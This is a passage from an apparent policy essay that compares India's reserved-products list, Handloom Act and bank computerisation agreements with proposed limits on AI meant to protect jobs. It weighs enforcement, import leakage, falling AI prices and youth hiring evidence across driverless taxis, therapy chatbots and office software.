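The government also runs a labelling scheme, the Handloom Mark, which identifies handwoven cloth. It had issued 29,402 registrations by June 2026, but only 815 shops were selling goods with the label, the same number as in March 2024. The label helps customers who want handwoven cloth, but it doesn't stop others from buying cheaper copies.

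The Act also doesn't stop imports, because it only bans production in India. Two members of parliament asked in 2026 whether cheap goods from China, Bangladesh and Vietnam were driving the handloom industry towards collapse. The minister replied that India imported only about 141 million rupees' worth of handloom products a year. That figure would not include foreign machine-made cloth that competes with Indian handlooms, so it doesn't answer their question.

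### What happened to the weavers

The 2019-20 handloom census counted 3.52 million weavers and allied workers, such as people who wind and dye yarn. More than 72 percent were women, and nearly nine in ten looms were in rural areas. Earlier censuses counted roughly 6.7 million workers in 1987-88, 6.5 million in 1995-96 and 4.3 million in 2009-10. The workforce shrank by nearly half in 32 years while the Act was in force.

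The steepest fall came after the government halved the list in 1996, but this is weak evidence that the longer list had been protecting people, because India was also opening to foreign trade and incomes were rising in those years. The Ministry of Textiles attributes the fall to competition from powerlooms and mills, cheaper imported fabric, changing tastes and alternative employment. If weavers left for better jobs, their leaving was not a failure of the policy.

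Subsidies make it harder to isolate the Act's effect. In 2023-24 the central government gave the states about 62 million rupees to enforce the Act, and released about 1.6 billion rupees to supply weavers with cheaper yarn. It also offered cheap loans, insurance and new worksheds. Handlooms might have survived on this support without the ban, or they might have declined faster without either.

The same ministry was subsidising powerlooms, which compete with handlooms. Since 2014-15 it had helped upgrade 209,748 plain powerlooms to semi-automatic ones, paying between half and 90 percent of the cost, up to a limit. Powerlooms also support many workers, not just a few rich mill owners. The 2013 survey counted 4.4 million powerloom workers, and a stricter ban might have moved work from them to handloom weavers without creating many jobs overall.

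### Computers in the banks

Bank unions negotiated limits on computers with their employers and never obtained a law against them. Negotiation was practical because the government had nationalised 14 large banks in 1969 and six more in 1980, which left state-owned banks with about nine-tenths of the country's deposits. The Indian Banks' Association, which represented the employers, already settled clerks' pay in industry-wide agreements, and the same arrangement could cover machines.

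At the time, clerks entered each deposit and withdrawal in a ledger by hand, worked out the new balance and checked one another's totals. Computers could do most of this work, and unions feared job losses. In September 1983 the Association and the main unions agreed to allow limited mechanisation. Branches could use electronic machines to post ledgers, and administrative offices could have some computers. The machines in different branches were not linked, so customers still had to use the branch that held their account.

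The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, wanted to go further. A committee under C. Rangarajan, then a deputy governor, produced a plan for phased mechanisation in 1984, and a second committee under him recommended wider computerisation in 1989. New agreements in 1987 and 1993 relaxed the limits, and the later one allowed busy branches to computerise fully. The unions accepted more machines in exchange for job security and extra pay for the clerks who operated them.

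The limits loosened in steps over about a decade, and then competition and official pressure pushed banks to computerise. From 1993 the Reserve Bank licensed new private banks, which used computers from the start and had no old ledgers to replace. In 1998 the Central Vigilance Commission, an anti-corruption body, told state-owned banks to put 70 percent of their business on computers by the beginning of 2001, because it thought computer records would make fraud harder. By about 2010 almost every branch of a state-owned bank was fully computerised.

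#### Staff and service

Bank employment did not collapse when computers arrived. It had grown quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, largely because the government pushed banks to open branches. In 2000-01 state-owned banks offered staff money to retire early, and roughly 100,000 people, more than a tenth of the workforce, accepted. Computers were one reason the banks could manage without them, but the banks were also under pressure to cut costs and had hired too many people in earlier decades.

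The agreements probably made service worse for customers, who could not withdraw money at another branch and had to wait while clerks updated ledgers. But the evidence is thin, because the agreements covered nearly all the large banks at once, leaving no similar group of unrestricted banks for comparison. The new private banks were faster, but they also chose richer customers and city locations, and hired younger staff. Studies of dereservation could make a cleaner comparison, between products that came off the list in different years.

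### Scattered looms and concentrated banks

Banks probably obeyed the limits on computers better than powerloom owners obeyed the handloom rules. A branch manager could not install a computer without the clerks noticing, and their union could complain to head office or strike. The clerks whom the rule protected therefore enforced it themselves, much as American dockworkers enforce their ban on automated port equipment. A handloom weaver, by contrast, cannot know what a powerloom in another district is weaving and has no bargaining power over its owner.

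Ownership mattered as well. The managers of a state-owned bank gained little personally from breaking an agreement, and a strike would have embarrassed the government. By contrast, the owner of six powerlooms keeps the whole profit from a copied saree. There were also only a few dozen large banks to watch, compared with hundreds of thousands of weaving units.

There are no inspection figures for banks, so the case that banks obeyed better rests on how slowly computers spread. But computers were also expensive in India in the 1980s, and state-owned banks facing little competition had few reasons to hurry, so some of the delay may have come from indifference rather than obedience.

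The bank limits were closely enforced, but the employers and unions that had written them relaxed them twice in ten years. The Handloom Act has lasted much longer, perhaps partly because it costs powerloom owners so little that they have little reason to campaign for its repeal. They did fight it in the Supreme Court, though, so they can't always have found it easy to ignore.

In banking, the protected work of posting ledgers by hand has disappeared, but many clerks kept their jobs, moved to other tasks and later left with a payment. Hand weaving, also protected, still supported millions of people in 2019-20, many of them poorly paid. Weavers who later received electronic jacquards had been earning an average of 360 rupees a day, and earned 560 with the new equipment.

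## Who chose the reserved products, and why ending the policy took 18 years

Indian banks and their unions renegotiated the limits on computers every few years, but nobody had to review the reserved list. A product stayed on it until officials removed it. The government began large-scale removals in April 1997 and finished in April 2015.

### How products got onto the list

The Expert Committee on Small Enterprises could find no official explanation of how the government had picked the reserved items or why it kept adding more. Martin and colleagues note that the only criterion in official documents was that small firms could make the item. But small firms made thousands of products that never went on the list, so this can't explain why officials chose the ones they did.

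The Expert Committee suspected lobbying. Eighty percent of the reserved items fell into 11 industry groups, and the rest were spread across 90 others. The Committee found no evidence that officials had been trying to pick the most promising industries.

The concentration is weaker evidence of lobbying than it looks. Chemicals made up 325 of the 1,045 reserved products, but the classification divides chemicals finely, and about 150 reserved products were dyes. A single decision to protect dye makers could have added dozens of entries. Any lobbying probably came from trade associations or a few well-connected firms, since most owners in the 1993 survey did not know the list existed.

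Governments of different parties lengthened the list. It had reached 180 items by 1976 under Indira Gandhi's Congress party. The Janata Party government of 1977 to 1980, whose industry minister was the left-leaning George Fernandes, added 324 items in one day in April 1978. After Gandhi returned to power in 1980, her government added several dozen more.

Her son Rajiv's government began to trim the list, removing 13 items in February 1987, including table fans and cycle dynamos (Parliament of India, 1987). Officials last added an item to the list in 1989, a minister said in the Lok Sabha's *Reserved Items for Small Scale Industries* (2007).

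Most of this growth came after officials had stopped checking whether reservation worked. The small-industry office reviewed new factories and output for a few selected items, but only until 1972-73.

### Why the 1991 reforms left the list alone

When the government announced the reforms of July 1991, it said that reservation would continue. Mohan, who worked on the reforms, recalls little discussion of the list of reserved products. Most opinion in government favoured protection. In 1990, to get a liberalising policy through a divided cabinet, he and his colleagues had disguised it as extra protection for small industry.

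By 1995 the list was harder to defend, because imports were competing with reserved products and the large factories with Carry On Business licences faced few rivals at home. The government's Advisory Committee on Reservation asked eight officials to review the list. They recommended removing 91 items according to the Development Commissioner (MSME), or 95 according to the Expert Committee. The officials said that for some products, no factory under the investment ceiling could achieve good quality.

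Officers from the small-industry office "strongly opposed" removing any product from the reserved list. They argued that reservation had created jobs and new entrepreneurs, and that small firms needed it more now that they faced multinationals and lower import duties. They also pointed to small industry's exports as proof of quality. Their office ran the policy, so they had a stake in keeping it.

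Small firms were divided over dereservation. Cycle-parts makers in Ludhiana and an association of small producers in Tamil Nadu wanted no change, and opponents warned that factories would close. Karnataka's small-industry association accepted partial removal. In the 1993 survey, 32 percent of associations favoured reservation, while 57 percent apparently wanted to phase it out.

The Expert Committee rejected ending reservation in phases partly because it thought few small factories would suffer, since small firms already survived alongside large ones in unreserved industries. The committee also wanted factories to start investing before import barriers fell further. Rich countries were due to end their clothing quotas within eight years, and Indian garment makers would then face rivals in those markets that the quotas had held back.

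### The order of removal

The government chose to phase out the list anyway. It removed the first 15 items, including ice cream, in April 1997. Mohan remembers no action on the Expert Committee's report until 2002, so he seems to have overlooked this batch.

Martin and colleagues count 51 products removed in 2002 and roughly 100 to 250 a year from 2003 to 2008. The table counts numbered items instead, using batch sizes from SME Times and ministers' parliamentary answers. Some totals come from subtraction.

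| Date | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | 15 | 821 |
| Later in 1997 to the end of 2006 | 495 | 326 |
| January 2007 | 87 | 239 |
| March 2007 | 125 | 114 |
| February 2008 | 79 | 35 |
| October 2008 | 14 | 21 |
| 2010 | 1 | 20 |
| April 2015 | 20 | 0 |

The government removed few products from the reserved list before 2002, and it took another six and a half years to remove the last 21.

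Ministers said the Advisory Committee weighed competitiveness, jobs, exports and whether small factories could make an item economically. They also consulted small-industry associations, and in Lok Sabha's *Dereservation of SSI Items* (2006), a minister described the choice of items as "marked generally by consensus". This consultation gave the associations considerable influence over the timing of dereservation.

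The Advisory Committee's membership also favoured the protected firms. In 1984 the government's top official for industrial development chaired it. By 1995 the chair was the top official for small industry, and the Development Commissioner for small industry was a member. The other members came from elsewhere in government, and none represented consumers or firms that wanted to enter the reserved markets.

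The products with the most producers tended to be removed from the reserved list late. Besides fire-clay bricks, the 2007 removals included bolts and nuts, sawn timber, shopping bags and centrifugal pumps, each with 200 to 500 producers. Martin and colleagues say this pattern is common, and that rich countries also waited until the final year to remove most of their clothing quotas.

Some items that officials recommended for removal in 1996 stayed reserved for more than a decade. Three kinds of plastic film were not freed until October 2008, according to Lok Sabha's *Reserved Items Under SSI* (2008). Steel almirahs (cupboards) were among the final 20 items, which the Ministry of Commerce and Industry freed in 2015.

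#### Pressure from imports and from parliament

Imports probably explain why removals sped up. Mohan says that from about 2001, India's commitments to the World Trade Organization let foreign companies freely sell almost all the reserved items in India. Removals picked up the next year. The finance ministry was also pushing for removals. Patnaik's *More SSI products may be dereserved* reports that in July 2004 it asked for a list of products to remove from reservation, but the small-industry ministry had not yet identified any.

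In October 2014 the Advisory Committee noted that all the remaining items could be imported, so there was no obvious case for reserving them, according to the government press release that TaxGuru reproduces. By Mohan's account, nearly all of them had been importable for 13 years, so imports don't explain the delay at the end.

Members of parliament kept asking whether the government was going too far. In Lok Sabha's *Dereservation of Items for SSI* (2003), one asked whether multinationals were behind the removal of products from the reserved list, and the minister denied it. In 2007 and 2008, ministers replied to worries about small firms by saying that two government-commissioned studies had found no harm, but the ministers gave no figures. Martin and colleagues later found that the smaller factories already making the dereserved products shrank.

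### Whether the government paid the transition aid

The Expert Committee proposed a fund of 5 billion rupees a year for five years. Divided equally among the about 210,000 registered small factories that made reserved products, it would have given each about 119,000 rupees in total, or 2 percent of the maximum value of machinery that a small factory could then own. The Committee meant to give the money only to factories that needed it, and to use it to attract larger bank loans.

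The government does not seem to have created the fund. When members of parliament asked in 2006 whether it had increased support for makers of dereserved products, the minister listed only general schemes for small industry, including loans without collateral and a 15 percent subsidy for new technology. Small factories also paid no excise duty on their first 10 million rupees of sales. Before inflation, this was twice the 5 million exemption the Committee had proposed for makers of reserved products, but it applied to small factories whatever they made.

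India had already failed to keep a similar promise to workers. In his 1991 budget the finance minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a National Renewal Fund to retrain and compensate people who lost jobs as industry modernised. The government set it up in 1992 and obtained a World Bank loan for it. The finance ministry then backed out, and Mohan says he never learned why. Small-industry associations would therefore have had good reason to doubt a second such promise and to fight to keep their protection.

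### Lobbying, caution or neglect

One explanation for the delay is that the people who gained from reservation were better organised than those who lost. A brickmaker whose livelihood depends on the list has more reason to join an association and write to a minister than a family that pays slightly more for bricks. This fits the opposition from the small-industry office and the late removal of products with many makers.

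The official explanation was caution. In the Lok Sabha's *De Reservation of Items Under SSI* (2008), the commerce minister, Kamal Nath, called the process "gradual and calibrated". A cautious government would also leave the most widely made products until last, so we can't tell from the order of removal which explanation is right.

But a cautious government would probably have published a timetable. Lehr and Restrepo argue for removing protection gradually because workers leave an industry slowly, and workers and owners can prepare better if they know the date. A brickmaker in 1997 could not tell whether protection would last two more years or ten. The government also offered no special help to the factories it exposed to competition.

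The government removed so few products from the reserved list before 2002 that most of the ones small firms hardly made must have stayed on it. It could have freed hundreds of these products in 1997 with little harm to anyone, so neither lobbying by small firms nor caution explains why it kept them reserved.

Neglect is a better explanation. Mohan blames the unstable governments of 1996 to 1999, and says later ones did not treat the list as a priority. He also says organised industry never pressed for change, but the Expert Committee records requests from several large companies. Arvind Mills wanted to make garments and knitted cloth, and Hindustan Lever wanted the government to take all food processing off the list. Each company was asking about its own products, though, and large firms that already held licences could gain from keeping rivals out.

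So neglect probably explains much of the slow start, and organised producers probably explain why bricks and bolts were removed so late. Phasing had one advantage over the immediate abolition that the Expert Committee wanted, because no government reversed the gradual removals. If a weak government had freed everything in 1997, it might have provoked enough opposition for its successor to restore the list. According to Panagariya, the idea that small firms would solve India's jobs problem still had supporters in 2014. Lok Sabha records show that after the list had gone, a member of parliament asked whether the government would reserve more items, and the minister replied that none was now reserved.

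### Would reviews, criteria or expiry dates have helped?

Indian officials had been reviewing the case for reservation since 1971, and the Advisory Committee met 14 times between its creation in 1984 and August 1995. But every product stayed reserved if the Committee did nothing, and the list did not change between July 1989 and the end of 1996.

India also had criteria on paper. The 1984 law told the Committee what to consider, and officials had grounds to remove an item if, for example, small factories failed to add capacity or raise output in line with demand. But no set threshold triggered removal, and officials lacked yearly production figures for each product. The criteria also left plenty of room for disagreement. In the 1995-96 review, the small-industry office insisted that small factories could make every reserved item without exceeding the investment ceiling, while the reviewing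 officials thought that some items needed more expensive plants.

Orders reserving a product gave a start date but no expiry date. If reservations had lasted ten years, the items added in April 1978 would have come off the list in April 1988 unless ministers renewed them. Probably nobody would have asked to renew an item that no small firm made. But brickmakers would have asked, and ministers could have renewed hundreds of items in a single order. Expiry dates are therefore better at removing rules that governments have neglected than rules that businesses lobby to keep.

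We can't tell from India's record whether expiry dates work, because the reserved items had none. The closest test is the clothing quotas, which rich countries had agreed to end by 2005. They did so on time, even though they left most products until the final year. India had also made an international commitment to end its own import restrictions. In both cases, foreign governments could complain if a country missed its deadline. A purely domestic expiry date has no such outside enforcement, so it may be easier to extend.

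## Would limits on AI hold better than limits on factories?

The reserved list restricted machines that stood in buildings, and India kept out most foreign goods for most of the time the list was in force. Large firms still found ways around the list. Limits on AI would have neither advantage. They would probably hold well where the public can see the AI, as with driverless taxis, and badly where it is a program on an office worker's laptop. Office work is also where the evidence of lost jobs is strongest.

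### What each kind of rule holds back

Reservation held back larger factories, which hire people, and registered factory jobs in the average district grew by about 6 percent when the government ended the policy. A limit on AI holds back software that may do the work itself, so ending it could reduce jobs. The Indian figures are therefore a poor guide to how a limit on AI would affect jobs.

The effect on jobs depends partly on how much more customers buy when a service gets cheaper. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, cites a study in which AI assistance helped customer support staff resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. At that rate, a call centre with 100 staff could do the same work with 87. If lower prices brought in 15 percent more work, it would need all 100 again. If they brought in 30 percent more, it would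 need 113, and a ban on the software would have prevented 13 jobs.

India's handloom law and its bank agreements are closer parallels to limits on AI than small-industry reservation is, because both limited a technique that saved labour. But neither gives a good measure of the jobs saved, and India's best evidence on jobs comes from reservation.

### Whether AI is displacing workers

Limits on AI can protect jobs only if AI would otherwise remove them. So far AI does not seem to have caused widespread job losses, but young people may be finding it harder to get their first job in some occupations.

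Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, compared with about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations where AI could do the largest share of the work.

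Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

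Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. AI probably explains some of it, though nobody knows how much yet.

India's Economic Survey cited the 2025 edition of this study as evidence that job prospects differ little between exposed and less exposed occupations. That is a fair reading for the workforce as a whole, but it leaves out young workers, the group that India, with so many new job-seekers, has most reason to watch.

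France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts among young people. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. But young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

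Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else is at least part of the cause.

Call-centre work is the clearest case of an occupation in decline. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such fall in the previous 62 quarterly readings. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while the others kept growing. Half of the workers who moved on went to other customer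 service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only about a tenth reached better-paid work such as technical support or software.

Yet contact centres in the Philippines added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Both figures could be right, because the decline began in rich countries and some of their work may have moved to cheaper ones. AI might even help move that work. Fortune (2026) cites research on an early translation tool that raised exports by eBay sellers by 17.5 percent, and quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks software that smooths over language differences makes it easier to trade labour between countries. Punongbayan adds that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without automation.

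If firms adjust to AI mainly by hiring less, rules on layoffs will miss most of the change. This may partly explain why no employer in New York had blamed AI for a mass layoff. Making dismissals harder would not help graduates who were never hired, and could make firms more reluctant to hire, as India's labour laws probably did.

### What an inspector can see

Inspectors could check an Indian factory's machines and invoices, but some AI use leaves no comparable evidence. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best freely available models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A law office could therefore use its own computer to run AI about as capable as what the leading companies offered a year earlier, and no supplier would have a record of how the office used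 it.

AI services that run on a company's own computers are, in principle, easier to monitor than factories. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts requests to its Claude models by kind of work and by whether the AI replaces or assists the person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to find where AI was automating tasks. A regulator with similar records could learn more about the past month's work than an official can by visiting a powerloom shed. But the index doesn't break tasks down by employer. To find out which clinic had let software make a treatment decision, officials might have to read what clients had told their therapists.

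There is little evidence yet on whether people obey AI rules, and it differs sharply between public and private uses. Waymo's errors on California's freeways happened in public, and the company then stopped more rides than the state required. But New York relies on employers to answer honestly in their layoff notices.

The therapy laws fall somewhere between these two. If a company advertises an AI therapist in violation of Illinois's law, a competitor or the social workers' association can see the advertisement and complain. It is harder to detect a licensed therapist who illegally lets a chatbot choose the treatment, since the client may never know. The law has been in force for only 16 months, and even a long record of fines would be as hard to interpret as the handloom cases, because few penalties could mean either that people obey the law or that violations go undetected.

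Surveys of employers can also miss some AI use. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because employers may not know what their staff do on their own phones.

### Leakage and export work

Imports became the main way around India's reserved list only after the government opened the country to trade. AI services face no such trade barriers, so someone in Illinois can open a chatbot run from another country as easily as one run from Chicago. The Illinois ban covers therapy offered over the internet, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

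Work done for foreign customers is harder to protect because, as with India's IT firms, limits at home can't stop the customers from automating it. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has begun to replace tasks once done by outsourcing workers. Revelio Labs reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

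Suppose an Indian call centre employs 100 people on a contract worth $1 million a year, and nearly all its costs are wages. A rival in the Philippines adopts AI, cuts its costs by a quarter and offers to do the work for $750,000. If the Indian centre can use AI too, it can match the offer and keep about 75 of its staff. If India bans it from using AI in order to save the other 25 jobs, the client will probably leave and all 100 people will lose their jobs.

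India could still limit AI in call centres that serve Indian customers, such as those of its state-owned banks. For export work, only the customer's government has much power to limit AI, and it has little reason to protect Indian workers. American politicians are more interested in moving the work back to the United States. The Straits Times column mentions a bipartisan bill in Congress called Keep Call Centers in America, and similar proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, and warns that clients may put off expanding in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. Such rules might not create many American jobs, because American staff cost more than Filipino ones, so a firm that has to answer its calls in the United States saves more by automating them.

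### A technology that gets cheaper every month

Rising machinery prices tightened India's investment ceiling until the government next raised it. AI prices are falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI research on five tests of mathematics, science and games, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for AI to answer three-quarters of a PhD-level science test correctly. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

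If officials capped a firm's spending on AI, as India capped a small factory's spending on machines, the cap would loosen by itself. A year later, the same budget could buy 13 times as much AI of the same ability.

A modest tax would also lose its effect quickly. If the price falls steadily at that rate, the drop cancels out a 10 percent tax in about two weeks. In the earlier example of a $100,000 worker and $30,000 software, only a tax above 233 percent would save the job, and falling prices would offset a tax of that size in less than six months. So a firm that had not found the software worthwhile at the old price would soon find it worthwhile even with the tax.

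The real delay would be longer, for several reasons. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and find that the price of a given ability falls more slowly over time, at about 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year, though even a fivefold fall would cancel a 10 percent tax in about three weeks. Nils Lehr, one of the economists who proposed a gradual tax on automation, asked in a comment on the Epoch AI summary how much of the fall reflects investors subsidising users. A firm that adopts AI also has to reorganise its work, check the output and train its staff. Those costs probably fall much more slowly, so a tax on the whole project would slow adoption for longer than a tax on the software alone.

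Rules about who may do a job survive falling prices better than rules about cost. A rule that a licensed person must conduct therapy applies equally whether the software costs $10 a session or 10 cents. Cheaper software makes breaking the rule more tempting, but the savings can't exceed the cost of the therapist. If a session with a therapist costs $100, a clinic that secretly replaces the therapist saves $90 when the software costs $10 and $99 when it costs $1.

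### Three uses of AI

The table gives a judgement on each of three uses, for a rule that keeps people in the work.

| | Driverless taxis | Therapy chatbots | Office software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials see a breach? | Yes, on the street | Mostly when a company sells the service openly | Rarely |
| What leaks? | Little, since nobody can import a taxi ride | Clients who turn to general-purpose chatbots | Work that moves to firms abroad |
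| Who pays? | Passengers, and perhaps people hurt in avoidable crashes | People who can't afford a therapist | Firms first, then their staff if customers leave |
| What could the rule buy? | Time for drivers to leave the trade | Honest labels and a person responsible for the care | Entry-level jobs, if officials could enforce it |

#### Driverless taxis

A limit on driverless taxis would hold better than India's reserved list did, because there are few operators, they need a permit, and a police officer can see whether anyone is at the wheel. The main doubt is whether the delay would help drivers much.

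Suppose a city has 10,000 taxi drivers, 8 percent of them leave each year, and the city bans driverless taxis for five years. If nobody new becomes a driver, only about 6,600 are left to face a sudden loss of work when the ban ends. If newcomers replace everyone who leaves, all 10,000 jobs are still at risk, and the ban has given drivers five more years of fares but only postponed the job losses. Protection can attract newcomers, as reservation seems to have drawn in too many small producers. A city that wants to protect its current drivers should therefore stop issuing new taxi licences during the ban and announce when the ban will end.

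Waymo says its cars crash far less than human drivers do. If that is right, a ban would lead to more injuries as well as costing passengers money, and the case for one is much weaker. A charge on each driverless ride might be a better compromise. Driverless rides are easier to define for tax purposes than most automation, and the company already records them. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so a charge of $2 would raise more than $50 million a year if passengers kept riding. The government could spend the money on the drivers.

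#### Therapy chatbots

The therapy laws can probably stop companies from openly selling software as a therapist. They can do much less about people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot, or therapists who rely on AI in private. So in practice they mainly control how services are labeled. That is still useful, because a person in distress who pays for therapy can expect a licensed human to be responsible for it. But Tennessee's narrower law on advertising may achieve much of what Illinois can enforce.

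The laws probably protect few jobs at the moment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers fared worse in occupations built on knowledge people can learn from books. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on skills learned through practice. Therapy seems closer to the practice-based kind, although the study did not examine therapists separately. The case for these laws rests on patients' safety, and they should be judged by whether patients do better under them.

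#### Office software

A ban on AI in office work would fail in most of the ways the reserved list did, and sooner. Many firms already use AI. Genre and Parpais found that French firms use it mainly in support functions and expect it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Software makers can also add AI to programs a firm already owns, so a manager might break the ban by installing an update.

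Office workers are less likely to report AI than Indian bank clerks were to report a new computer, because the workers who can see the software often find it useful. In the customer support study that Punongbayan cites, less experienced staff gained the most from AI. The people AI harms may be applicants the firm never hires, who are not in the office to report it.

A ban on AI might not hurt customers much at first. The French firms do not expect AI to lower their selling prices significantly, which suggests they expect to keep most of the savings. If so, a ban would cost the owners more than the customers, whereas reservation made goods more expensive or worse for everyone. Customers would lose more once foreign competitors began to pass their savings on.

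If the main harm is that firms hire fewer beginners, a government could try to increase that hiring directly. Punongbayan wants employers to offer paid apprenticeships and supervised routes into harder work, because automation removes the simple tasks recruits used to learn from. A subsidy for each trainee would be far easier to run than a ban on software, since tax and payroll records already list whom a firm employs. Some of the money would go to firms that would have hired the trainee anyway. The subsidy would do little good if firms let the trainees go when it ran out, so officials would need to check how many were still employed a year or two later.
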